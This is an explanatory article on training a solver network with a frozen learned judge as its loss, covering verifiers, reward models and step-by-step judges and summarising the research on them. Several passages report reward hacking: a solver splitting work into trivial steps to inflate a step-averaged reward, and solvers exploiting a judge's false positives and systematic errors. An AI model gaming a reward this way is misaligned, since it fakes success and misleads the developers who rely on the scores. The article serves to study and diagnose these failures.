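# Training a solver with a learned judge as its loss function

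## The two networks and what each is asked to do

A learned judge is a neural network that estimates whether a proposed decision is correct. Developers can train a second network, the solver, to produce decisions that the judge scores highly. The judge then replaces the hand-written formula that usually measures a network's errors. This method suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot write down what makes it good, or where they could check a few hundred attempts but not the far larger number that training requires.

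A neural network computes its output from its input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps over many examples. Each step needs a loss, which is a single number that is large when the output is bad, and the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A reward is a score with the opposite sign, which training tries to increase. It grades an output the network has already produced, and on its own it contains no information about what a better output would have been.

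### Definitions

A hospital ward, for example, needs a staff timetable every week. The task, x, consists of the staff list, the shifts to fill, the leave requests and the rules on rest. A decision, y, is a filled-in timetable. The ward manager knows some requirements that nobody has written down, such as which new nurse should not work nights alone, so the manager can check a timetable completely but a program cannot.

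True correctness, c(x,y), is 1 if the timetable meets the requirements and 0 if it does not. It depends only on the task and the decision. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* makes this point about what it calls the ground truth verifier, and adds that a person may still need more information to work out the value, just as an examiner marks faster with an answer key.

The judge, J(x,y), takes a task x and a decision y and returns a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the decision is correct. The solver takes a task x and produces a decision y with probability π(y|x). Developers want the solver's decisions to have a high average c, but they cannot compute c on demand, so they train the solver on J instead, typically with the loss −log J(x,y). With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 for a score of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a score of 0.1.

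### The scheme in order

1. The developers collect tasks together with proposed timetables, good and bad, and the manager marks each one with its value of c.
2. They train the judge on these marked pairs. Its loss is large when its score is far from the manager's mark.
3. They fix the judge's weights. From here on it is a frozen judge.
4. The solver receives a task, which need not be one that the manager has ever seen, and proposes a timetable.
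5. The frozen judge scores the proposal.
6. Training adjusts the solver's weights to make high scores more likely, either by passing a gradient back through the judge or by treating the score as a reward. The process then returns to step 4 with another task.

The manager's work ends at step 1, while steps 4 to 6 may run for days. That saving is one of the advantages that Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, claim for a separately trained judge, which they call a reward model. Reinforcement learning, the family of methods that train a network from rewards, could take weeks of real time to learn an Atari game when they wrote, and nobody could have graded every move. (In their own version the judge goes on learning from the user while the solver trains, so step 3 never quite happens.)

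The judge receives tasks, decisions and, during its own training only, the manager's marks. It has no access to the solver's weights and gets no feedback on whether its scores in step 5 were right. The solver receives tasks and the weight updates produced by the judge's scores. In the plain scheme, it never receives the manager's marks or an example timetable to copy. So once the judge is frozen, true correctness influences training only through what the judge learned in step 2.

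### Imitating model answers instead

The more familiar way to train a solver is to give it example answers. For each past week, the developers take the timetable y* that the manager used and minimise −log π(y*|x), which makes that timetable more probable. This needs no judge and no bad examples. However, a week usually has many valid timetables, and this method trains the solver on only one of them. If Ana and Ben are interchangeable and the manager put Ana on Monday morning and Ben on Monday evening, swapping their shifts would give an equally good timetable.

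Suppose one solver proposes the swapped timetable 99% of the time and the manager's own version 1% of the time. It is always correct, but its imitation loss is −log 0.01, or about 4.6. A second solver proposes the manager's version half the time and otherwise a timetable that puts Ana on both shifts, which the rules forbid. It is wrong half the time, but its imitation loss is only about 0.7, so the worse solver has the lower imitation loss. If a judge gives 0.98 to both valid timetables and 0.05 to the double booking, the average loss is about 0.02 for the first solver and 1.5 for the second, so the better solver now has the lower loss.

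Imitation can also blend valid answers into an invalid one. Thuerey, Holl and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *Physics-based Deep Learning* with a small network that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and must output a y with y² = x. Either the positive or the negative square root is correct. For each of 200 values of x, they chose one of the two roots at random as the target and trained the network to minimise the squared distance to it. The best prediction under that loss is the average of the two roots, which is zero, so the network learned to output values near zero, which are wrong for almost every x. They then trained an identical network to minimise the squared difference between y² and x, which checks the answer without comparing it to a target. This network learned one of the two roots, depending on its random starting weights, although it remained inaccurate for x near zero.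 The check was a known formula, so the example shows the benefit of checking answers but not the risk that a learned judge is mistaken.

The effect also appears on larger problems. *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces* (Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues, 2020) studied puzzles such as Sudoku grids with several valid completions. A training method that accounted for the multiple solutions improved accuracy by up to 21 percentage points over baselines.

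More data does not always fix this problem with imitation, as *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows. In the paper's simplest case, the possible answers are 0 and 1, and there are two candidate definitions of success. Under the first, only 0 is ever correct, while under the second both answers are. If the first is true, every demonstration shows a 0. But those demonstrations fit the second definition equally well, so a learner that only maximises the likelihood of what it has seen may answer 1 on a new question. The paper proves that such a learner can be wrong almost all the time at any sample size, if most questions at test time are new.

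The same paper shows that imitation works well when the demonstrator is always correct and its habits belong to a small known set of possible behaviours. The error of maximum likelihood then shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of demonstrations. A manager with varied habits is harder to copy than one who fills in every timetable by the same simple routine, even when the rules for the timetables are simple.

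A yes-or-no verdict on the solver's own proposal carries information that a model answer lacks. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of feedback, and one of its constructions can be adapted to a ward with three possible timetable patterns. On an ordinary ward, pattern 1 is always acceptable, and so is either pattern 2 or pattern 3, but which of those two is acceptable varies unpredictably from week to week. On one unusual ward, patterns 2 and 3 are always acceptable and pattern 1 never is. A learner that proposes pattern 1 once can keep using it if the verdict is yes, or switch to pattern 2 if the verdict is no, and all its later proposals will be acceptable. A learner that only watches a manager who happens never to use pattern 1 cannot find out which ward it is on, however long it watches.

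Even where demonstrations and verdicts both suffice, learning from demonstrations can take far more data. With at most ℓ correct answers per task and a target error rate ε, Hanneke and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations may have to grow like (1/ε)^ℓ for problems that need only about 1/ε verdicts, ignoring logarithmic factors. With three correct answers per task, halving the error would then take eight times as many demonstrations but only about twice as many verdicts. This result assumes that the verdicts are true values of c. A judge only estimates c, so the advantage carries over only to the extent that its estimates are right.

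Joshi and colleagues also describe a learner that does succeed using demonstrations alone, because it models what counts as correct and ignores the demonstrator's habits. It keeps a weight for each candidate definition of success and gives the answer accepted by the definitions with the most total weight. After each demonstration, it discards every definition that would reject the demonstrated answer, and it doubles the weight of every definition that accepts the demonstrated answer but would have rejected the learner's own. The total weight starts at the number of candidates, |R|, and never rises above it, while the weight of the true definition doubles at every mistake. After M mistakes, 2^M is therefore at most |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|. A large network has too many possible settings to keep a separate weight for each, so this result shows more about what demonstrations contain than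 about how to train such a network.

A related method has worked on a small scale. The system in *Scalable Coupling of Deep Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2023) learned the rules of Sudoku from example solutions, representing them as numerical penalties, without comparing its own solutions with the ones provided. For every test grid with several valid completions, it found a valid one.

### The division of roles

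The judge's weights contain the definition of success, and the solver's weights contain a method for reaching it. Isola's lecture slides on image generation, *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), label the loss "What should I do" and the network "How should I do it?" The slides then replace the hand-designed loss with a second network, the discriminator, and describe it as a loss function for the generator, the network that makes the images. Leike and colleagues also divide the problem into a "What?" and a "How?"

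Because the solver and the judge are separate networks, developers who obtain a stronger solver can train it against their existing judge. They can also, at least in principle, examine the judge's definition of success separately from the behaviour it produces.

The two roles are also asymmetric. *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that anyone with a judge can build a solver of sorts by adding a search that generates candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. There is no general way to build a judge from a solver. A solver needs to find only one valid timetable per week, so a low probability under π may mean that a timetable is invalid or that the solver has settled on a different valid one.

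### A wrong judge and a weak solver

Since success now depends on two networks, a bad result has two basic explanations. The judge may be wrong, so that the solver has learned to satisfy a mistaken definition. Or the solver may be weak, so that it fails to satisfy a definition that was perfectly good. Say that the judge accepts a decision when J(x,y) is above 0.5. Every incorrect decision is then either accepted or rejected, and the solver's error rate splits into two parts:

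P(c = 0) = P(accepted and c = 0) + P(rejected and c = 0)

The first part consists of false positives that the judge failed to catch. In the second part, the judge was correct but the solver still produced a bad decision.

Neither the scores nor the outputs alone can separate the two. A high average score is what both a good solver and a fooled judge would produce. Looking only at how the trained solver behaves has the opposite defect, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, observe: bad behaviour could come from a bad learned reward or from a failure to optimise a good one. The developers need both readings on the same decisions. So they draw a random sample of the solver's current output, record the judge's verdicts, and ask the manager for the true value of c. An invented sample of 200 timetables might look like this:

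| | Correct (c = 1) | Incorrect (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 120 | 50 |
| Judge rejects | 10 | 20 |

The solver gets 70 of the 200 timetables wrong, and the judge accepts 50 of those 70 (false positives). More training against the same judge does not penalize these errors, so the judge needs better data or a better design. Fixing the 20 errors that the judge rejects takes a longer training run or a more capable solver. The judge also wrongly rejects 10 correct timetables, a less visible error that pushes the solver away from good decisions. A sample of this size is enough for a rough diagnosis, since the false-positive share of 25% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

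The bottom right cell is easy to misread. If the judge rejects every correct timetable for a certain kind of week, a solver that follows the scores cannot reach a correct one, and its failures will look like a weakness in the solver. The developers can test for this by giving the judge a timetable that the manager knows is valid for the same week. If the score is high, the fault lies with the solver.

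A clean table covers only the tasks in the sample and the decisions that this particular solver makes, so it does not prove that the judge is right in general. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. As long as A is available, the solver chooses it and every check succeeds. If A becomes unavailable, the solver chooses C, the user's least preferred outcome. Gleave and colleagues propose measuring the distance between the learned reward and the true one directly, without training a solver, but the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks.

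Another test is to train a fresh solver against the same judge. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that some learned rewards that had seemed adequate for the solver trained alongside them failed to train a new one from scratch. Inspecting the judge directly has revealed related problems. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined which parts of the input affected the score and found that learned rewards often relied on incidental features of their training environment.

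## How the judge is trained, and how verifiers, reward models, discriminators and value functions differ

The judge learns from decisions labelled with their true correctness, c(x,y), and its usual loss is the cross-entropy:

loss = −c log J(x,y) − (1 − c) log(1 − J(x,y))

Only one of the two terms applies to each example, because c is either 1 or 0. For a correct timetable, the loss is −log J, the same formula as the solver's loss. For an incorrect one, it is −log(1 − J), which grows as J rises.

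This loss is why the score can be read as a probability. Suppose the judge cannot tell a group of timetables apart, so it gives them all the same score J, and a fraction p of them are correct. The average loss over the group is −p log J − (1 − p) log(1 − J), which is lowest when J equals p. The average of the squared error (J − c)² is also lowest there. The main difference is that the loss on a confident mistake never exceeds 1 under squared error but grows without limit under cross-entropy. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used squared error and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

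For text, the judge is usually a language model, a network already trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of writing. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one token in the vocabulary and used the model's output for that token, shifted and rescaled, as the judge's score. They got slightly better results when the judge started from the solver's weights than when it started from the original language model.

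### Where the incorrect decisions come from

The ward manager's files contain plenty of good timetables and few bad ones. The developers could make more bad ones by shuffling names at random, but a shuffled timetable breaks dozens of rules, and the judge can reject it by detecting any one of them. Training on such examples would do little to help the judge assess proposals from a half-trained solver, which may break only one rule.

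The judge learns little from incorrect timetables that it already scores near 0. Its network computes a raw number z and converts it to a score with the logistic function, J = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to z is J − c, where c = 0 for an incorrect timetable. Once shuffled timetables score 0.001, each further one contributes a gradient of only 0.001, while an incorrect timetable that scores 0.9 contributes 900 times as much. So developers usually collect the incorrect decisions from the solver itself.

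Cobbe and colleagues did this for school maths. They fine-tuned a solver (trained an existing language model further) on about 7,500 problems with written solutions. They stopped after two passes through the data because further training made the solver's solutions less varied, and the judge has to be trained on a varied sample. They then sampled 100 solutions per problem from the solver and marked each one correct if its final answer matched the known answer.

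Cobbe and colleagues used their judge, which they call a verifier, only to rank solutions, not to update the solver's weights. On each test problem, the solver wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest score. With this method, a solver with 6 billion weights slightly outperformed a fine-tuned one with 175 billion weights that answered once. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions up to 400 and then fell, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the judge scores highly. They also found that a large solver with a small judge did much better than a small solver with a large judge. They suspected that the judge often relied on coarse cues that separate one particular solver's good solutions from its bad ones. Such a judge may not work as well on a different solver's solutions.

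A judge learns more from some of the solver's errors than from others. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) looked for wrong-answer solutions that their current judge rated highly, since the judge had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. To measure the benefit at lower cost, they used a large judge instead of human labellers. A small judge scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions selected for training, 80% were the highest-scoring wrong ones, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, right or wrong. They estimate that this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform sampling. They expected to gain more by repeatedly retraining the small judge during the process, but this was unstable for reasons they could not identify.

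The mix of labels within each task matters too. If every timetable for a holiday week in the training data is wrong, the judge can lower its loss by recognising holiday weeks, without examining the timetable. Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, addressed this problem in competition maths by removing every question for which their solver had produced only correct or only incorrect solutions, because such questions train the judge to estimate difficulty instead of finding errors. A judge trained without this filter was less accurate, and the gap widened as training went on.

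Another weakness of labels based on the final answer is that a solution with faulty reasoning still counts as correct if its answer is right. Lightman and colleagues tested how much this matters by training judges on the same solutions with two sets of labels. The judges trained on verdicts from a large judge, which can catch faulty reasoning, selected noticeably better solutions than those trained on the final-answer check.

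### Learning from comparisons

Sometimes nobody can mark a decision as correct or incorrect, but people can choose between two of them. The judge then returns a number r(x,y) of any size, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons published in 1952, turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability. If a person preferred y1 to y2, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2))

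If the preferred timetable scores 3 and the other scores 1, the model gives that preference a probability of σ(2), or 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. With the scores reversed, the loss is 2.13. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores on the same task. A score of 3 does not indicate whether a timetable is valid. If two timetables both break the rest rules, the manager may still prefer the one that breaks them less often. The judge then learns to rank that timetable higher, but does not learn that both are unacceptable.

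Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this loss to train deep networks on tasks without giving them a reward formula. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip. The judge assigned a reward to every moment, and the total over a clip replaced r in the formula. A tie counted as half a preference for each clip. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of the answers were random, which keeps the loss on any clear choice below about 3.

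People were asked to compare clips rather than score them because they found comparisons much easier to make consistently. On the robot tasks, comparisons also worked much better than scores when a program supplied both without error, probably because the size of the rewards varied too much to predict well. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the solver nearly matched one trained on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the solver learned a good deal on most of the seven games, but it never learned to beat the first level of Qbert. A simulated robot also learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

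Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while the solver trained. When they instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, the judge captured only part of the true reward. On Pong, the solver sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies.

Developers later applied the same loss to whole pieces of text, and most reward models for chat systems were trained this way. In much of maths and coding, developers have replaced the learned judge with a program that compares the final answer with a known one, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method requires answers that a simple rule can check. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) extends it to other subjects by using a learned judge that receives a reference answer along with the solver's. The judge's confidence that the solver's answer is correct becomes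 the reward. Judging is easier with a reference answer, but every training task needs one.

### Six kinds of network compared

Verifiers, reward models, discriminators and value functions often share an architecture, and several of them share a loss. But their labels come from different sources, so their scores mean different things.

| Network | Input | Training label | Meaning of the score | Does it define the goal? |
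|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier | Task and finished decision | Correct or incorrect, often from a check of the final answer | Probability that the decision is correct | Yes |
| Step-by-step (process) verifier | Task, earlier steps and the next step | Correct or incorrect, for each step | Probability that the step is correct | Yes if it supplies the whole reward; otherwise it supplements a check of the result |
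| Reward model | Task and output | People's ratings or choices between outputs | How much people would like the output; with comparisons, only relative to other outputs | Yes |
| Discriminator | A decision, sometimes with its task | Reference example or solver's output | Probability that the decision is a reference example | Yes, as resemblance to the references |
| Value function | State or partial solution | Rewards that arrived later | Expected reward still to come | No, it only helps to reach it |
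| Judge that writes a critique | Task and decision | Correct or incorrect, sometimes with a model critique to copy | Probability of a "yes" verdict after the critique | Yes |

The names overlap. Many papers call an outcome verifier an outcome reward model and a step-by-step verifier a process reward model, even when no human preferences are involved. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the two by their inputs and outputs, as in the first two rows. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that the kind of judge does not determine how developers must collect its labels. They can train a judge of individual steps without anyone marking the steps.

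A discriminator is trained with the same cross-entropy loss as an outcome verifier, but the solver's outputs get the label 0 even when they are correct.

The value function, or critic, in actor-critic methods estimates how much reward is still to come from the current position, so a move that turns out better than expected can be identified. It does not judge the task. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari solver with a method of this kind, using a separate judge whose rewards came from people's choices and defined good play. If that judge had rewarded losing, the critic would have learned to assign high values to losing positions. Errors in the critic can slow training or make it unstable, but later rewards correct them, whereas in the plain scheme nothing corrects the errors of a frozen judge.

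The judge built by Cobbe and colleagues is close to a value function. They trained it to predict, after every token, whether the finished solution would be correct, and they describe this as a value function over tokens. At the last token, the prediction evaluates a complete solution. At earlier tokens, it forecasts whether this solver will finish correctly, so a sound first half should get a low value if the solver usually makes mistakes in the second half. Predicting at every token made the judge learn more slowly than one that scored only finished solutions, but it eventually performed better and was less prone to overfitting. It still served as a judge, because its labels came from checking answers and its scores determined which solution the system returned.

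Step-by-step verifiers can also become more like value functions. In a mathematical argument, a step can be right even if the solver goes wrong afterwards. When a model carries out a series of actions, such as using software, it may be unclear what would make a single action correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers then estimate the action's quality from the eventual outcome. A judge trained on such labels predicts success from that point onwards.

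### Marking each step

Step labels show where the mistake in a wrong solution is, whereas an outcome label shows only that there is one. Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and used the marks up to the first mistake. The resulting dataset has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

A judge that scores each step gives a solution several scores, which must be combined into one to compare solutions. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities to get the probability that every step is correct. A solution with twenty steps, each with a 0.98 probability of being correct, scores 0.67, so this rule favours short solutions when the judge is slightly unsure about every step.

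Lightman and colleagues' judge picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. An outcome verifier did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. The judge and the verifier had different training data, so the team ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed, and step labels gave better selection at every dataset size. Uesato and colleagues (2022), however, had found similar final performance from step and outcome labels on grade-school maths. Lightman and colleagues did not train a solver on the scores in either experiment.

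### Judges that reason before the verdict

A judge that outputs a score directly has to detect any error in a single pass through the network. If it can write out its checks first, it can redo a calculation and compare the results. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained language models to do this in *Generative Verifiers* (2024; ICLR 2025). The judge receives a problem and a solution, writes a critique, and then answers whether the solution is correct. Its score is the probability of the token "Yes", averaged over 32 critiques because any one critique may contain a mistake.

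In one example, two streaming services normally cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for buying both. The solution leaves out the word "each" and applies the discount to $10 instead of $20. A judge trained as an ordinary classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The judge that wrote critiques calculated the correct price of $16 and gave the solution a score of 0.0015.

The critiques in the training data also came from a language model. Zhang and colleagues showed it a reference solution, which made errors easier to find, and kept only the critiques whose verdict was right. They left the reference out when they trained the judge, because the judge would not have one after training.

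Selecting solutions with this judge raised accuracy from 73% to 93.4% on grade-school problems, and from 28% to 44.6% on the harder MATH problems, which the judge had not trained on. These gains are measured against taking a single solution, so they include the benefit any decent judge would bring. The judge's advantage over a classifier was smaller where Zhang and colleagues report both, at 56.1% against 53.0% on college mathematics and 53.5% against 50% on abstract algebra. Most of this advantage came from the critique. A version that answered "Yes" or "No" without first writing a critique was comparable to a classifier or slightly better. The solver stayed fixed, and Zhang and colleagues left using such judges in reinforcement learning to future work.

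Their judge learned by copying critiques. Shi and Jin instead used reinforcement learning to let a judge, Heimdall, find its own way of checking solutions. Heimdall writes a long chain of reasoning and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect. It receives a reward of +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it does not, so training makes the reasoning that led to right verdicts more likely. Another language model wrote 16 solutions for each training problem, and a program labelled them by their final answers.

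On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the accuracy of Heimdall's verdicts rose from 62.5% to 94.5% during training. A majority vote over many verdicts per solution raised it to 97.5%. These figures are probably slightly too high, because Shi and Jin used the same problems to choose which version of the judge to keep. The 2025 competition is a cleaner test, and accuracy with voting there was 96.0%. They then used the verdicts and the frequency of each answer to choose among the solver's answers to the 2025 problems. This raised the solver's accuracy from 54.2% to 70.0% with 16 times the computation, and to 83.3% with more.

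A reward of +1 or −1 gives the judge no incentive to report uncertainty. If it is 60% sure that a solution is correct, it maximizes its expected reward by always answering "correct". Repeating the judgment and counting the votes recovers some information about confidence. *Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that depends on the judge's confidence. The judge reasons about two solutions and rates each from 0 to 10. A rating v is converted into a probability p = 0.1 + 0.08v, and the reward is log p if the solution is correct and log(1 − p) if it is not. This is the cross-entropy with its sign reversed, and keeping p between 0.1 and 0.9 prevents extreme penalties. For a correct solution the reward is −0.1 at a rating of 10, −0.7 at 5 and −2.3 at 0, so a middle rating is best when the evidence is balanced. Before this training, the model rated almost everything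 highly. Because each solution has its own label, the judge can also learn to reject both, which a judge trained only on comparisons cannot.

Rewarding a judge for its final verdict may also improve how it judges individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a judge only for predicting whether a solution's outcome is correct, and reports that its assessments of steps improve too. Checking each step accurately leads to the right verdict more often, so the reward reinforces it. This argument holds only if the outcome depends on the steps and the judge cannot predict it without working through them.

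Judges that reason have overtaken the score-only classifier of 2021. Some, such as the proof judge in DeepSeekMath-V2, are now used to train solvers rather than to rank their answers.

### Step labels without known answers

Human step labels are expensive, and most automatic substitutes need the correct answer to each problem. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) replaces both with repeated checking. One language model wrote 8 solutions to each of 8,000 maths problems. A second, larger model checked every solution 16 times without knowing the answer, marking each step as correct or incorrect, and the majority verdict became the step's label. From a solution's 16 written checks, Rahman and colleagues kept one that agreed with the majority on every step. They then trained the judge to reproduce the checks they had kept.

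They tested the judge on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts had marked the first error, if any. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a judge cannot do well by accepting or rejecting everything. The judge scored 67.5, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks and 66.4 for one trained on checks made with the correct answer in view. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, scored 61.9. The comparison did not include newer models that reason at length.

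Surprisingly, labels made without the answer are slightly better than labels made with it. Rahman and colleagues explain that a model given the answer tends to approve flawed steps when the final result is right and reject sound steps when the result is wrong. Their hand labels for 788 steps matched the majority vote 89% of the time and single checks 76% of the time. However, voting removes only errors that vary between checks, so if the checking model misunderstands a theorem the same way every time, the majority label will also be wrong.

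The judge then provided the reward for training a solver with 7 billion weights. This solver averaged 47.4% across six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a solver trained by checking its final answers against the known ones. It scored higher on all six, but its lead is less secure than the averages suggest, because two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each and it led by one problem on each.

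The judge that was best at detecting errors did not produce the best solver. It scored 67.5 on ProcessBench and marked steps without giving reasons, and the solver trained on its verdicts averaged 44.1%. A judge that explained each mark scored 65.7 on ProcessBench, but the solver trained with it averaged 47.4%.

Both of those solvers received a reward based only on the judge's final verdict. When Rahman and colleagues also rewarded the fraction of steps marked correct, the solver learned to split simple operations into many trivial steps, and this reward design gave the lowest accuracy of the four they tried. Padding a solution with trivial steps can raise an average over steps, but it lowers the product that Lightman and colleagues used.

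Some later papers question the use of step judges as the main reward. *VeriGate* (2026) argues that step judges learn from imperfect labels and may meet unfamiliar solutions, so a solver trained directly on their scores can exploit their systematic errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* objects that step judges are opaque and open to gaming, problems that answer checking had removed. It proposes a program that checks each step against declared rules, which works only where someone can write such rules. The ScalePRM results show that a learned step judge can nevertheless match or beat answer checking in maths if the developers find and block the exploits. Rahman and colleagues have not tested the judge on tasks without an answer key, where it would be most useful.

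### What 90% accuracy means when the solver is weak

A judge's accuracy depends on the mix of decisions in the test, which may be very different from the mix the solver produces. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct decisions and rejects 90% of incorrect ones, and the solver is correct 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 decisions, the judge accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones and 95 of the 950 incorrect ones. Only about 32% of the 140 accepted decisions are correct. If every accepted decision gets the same reward, more than two thirds of the reward goes to incorrect decisions.

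Overall accuracy does not show the problem. This judge is right on 90% of the decisions, but a judge that rejected every decision would be right on 95%. The earlier table of 200 timetables avoids this by listing the judge's errors on correct and incorrect decisions separately.

The calculation is shorter with odds. The odds that a decision is correct start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Acceptance multiplies them by the ratio of the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect decisions, 0.9/0.1 = 9, which gives 9 to 19, or a 32% chance of being correct. The same judge's acceptances are least reliable at the start of training, when the solver has the most to learn, and become much more reliable as the solver improves. If the solver is correct 20% of the time, 69% of accepted decisions are correct, and if it is correct 50% of the time, 90% are.

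The same correction applies to the score itself. Developers often train a judge on equal numbers of correct and incorrect decisions, as Zhang and colleagues did. A score of 0.9 then means a 90% chance of being correct only if half of the decisions it judges are correct. For a solver that is right 5% of the time, the same score corresponds to about 32%, assuming that its correct and incorrect decisions otherwise resemble those in the training data. The correction matters when a fixed threshold decides what to accept, but much less when ranking solutions to one task, because it lowers all the scores without changing their order.

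Published accuracies need the same adjustment. The solver in the Heimdall experiments was correct on about 54% of the 2025 competition problems, so the judge's 96% accuracy was measured on a nearly even mix of correct and incorrect solutions. If the judge were 96% accurate on both kinds of solution for problems that the solver gets right 5% of the time, only about 56% of the solutions it accepted would be correct.

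Accepting more of the correct decisions helps little. In the original example, a judge that accepted all 50 correct decisions and still accepted 95 incorrect ones would raise the correct share of accepted decisions from 32% to only 34%. For that share to reach 90%, a judge that accepts 45 correct decisions can accept only 5 of the 950 incorrect ones, which means a false-positive rate of about 0.5% instead of 10%.

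## How a score changes the solver

A score affects the solver only when training converts it into changes in the solver's weights. Developers can differentiate the score with respect to those weights, treat it as a reward for decisions the solver has sampled, or retrain the solver on its best-scoring samples. Which method they use depends mainly on the kind of decision the solver makes. An image is a list of continuous numbers, so a small change in the weights slightly alters the image and its score. A timetable or a sentence is a series of discrete choices, such as whether Ana or Ben works the Monday shift, with no intermediate options.

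### Differentiating through the judge

If the decision consists of continuous numbers and the judge is a neural network, the path from the solver's weights θ to the loss L is a single differentiable calculation. The chain rule gives

dL/dθ = (dL/dJ) × (dJ/dy) × (dy/dθ)

The first factor is −1/J when the loss is −log J. The second is the judge's slope, which measures how much the score changes when each part of the decision changes slightly. The third measures how much the decision changes when each of the solver's weights changes slightly. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, works backwards from the loss through the judge and then through the solver. The developers keep the judge frozen and update only the solver's weights, θ.

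Suppose a solver with a single weight outputs y = θx. With x = 2 and θ = 1.5, the decision is 3. The judge scores this decision 0.4, and the slope of its score at that point is 0.1. Then dL/dθ = −2.5 × 0.1 × 2 = −0.5, so raising θ lowers the loss. A step of size 0.1 moves θ to 1.55 and the decision to 3.1, which raises the score to about 0.41. For a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, the same backward pass gives a direction of improvement for each of 786,432 numbers.

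The form of the loss affects how quickly a poor solver improves. Suppose the judge computes its score as J = σ(z), and a decision scores 0.01. The derivative of −log J with respect to z is −(1 − J), or −0.99. If the developers minimised 1 − J instead, the derivative would be −J(1 − J), or about −0.01, and the solver would learn almost nothing from its worst decisions.

The idea is older than deep learning. Jordan and Rumelhart (1992), in *Forward Models*, called the problem learning with a "distal teacher", after presenting a version of it in *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning* (1991). A teacher can tell a robot arm where its hand should end up, but not which forces its joints should apply. The error is measured in the hand's position, but the controller outputs forces, and the physical system that turns forces into positions is unknown. They therefore train a second network,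 the forward model, to predict the position from the forces, and then send the position error back through it to the controller. *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling* notes that developers can often train the forward model separately, because it depends only on the physical system. A frozen judge takes the forward model's place in this calculation. But a forward model only has to predict what will happen, because the goal is given as a known target, whereas a judge has to learn the goal as well.

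Silver and colleagues brought the method into reinforcement learning in 2014 as the deterministic policy gradient. The solver outputs an action a = μ(s) in state s, and a value function q(s,a) evaluates it. As *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes it, the update is

θ ← θ + α (dμ/dθ)(dq/da)

where α is the step size. Developers often alternate between updating the value function and updating the solver. They can also train the value function fully on a fixed dataset first and the solver afterwards, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, and that order matches the frozen-judge scheme. The same tutorial treats ordinary regression as a special case, in which a formula for the distance to a known answer replaces the learned network.

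Di Cerbo, Hirsa and Shayaan (2021), in *Regularized Generative Adversarial Network*, trained an image generator against a frozen classifier. They were working with an artist who cuts patterns out of paper, so each pattern had to be one connected piece. Each of their 10,000 synthetic training images showed 8 to 20 separate dark blobs, so the generator had no examples of a connected pattern to copy.

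A program can measure connectedness exactly, as the area of the largest blob divided by the total dark area. But backpropagation gets no useful gradient from this score, because its slope is zero almost everywhere. Two equal discs, for example, score 0.5 however close together they are, and the score jumps to 1 when they touch. Adding the exact score to the generator's loss did not work. Di Cerbo and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict which of 11 bands an image's score fell into. It was about 80% accurate, and its output varied smoothly with the pixels. They froze the classifier and trained the generator to maximise its output, while a discriminator kept the images similar to the training set.

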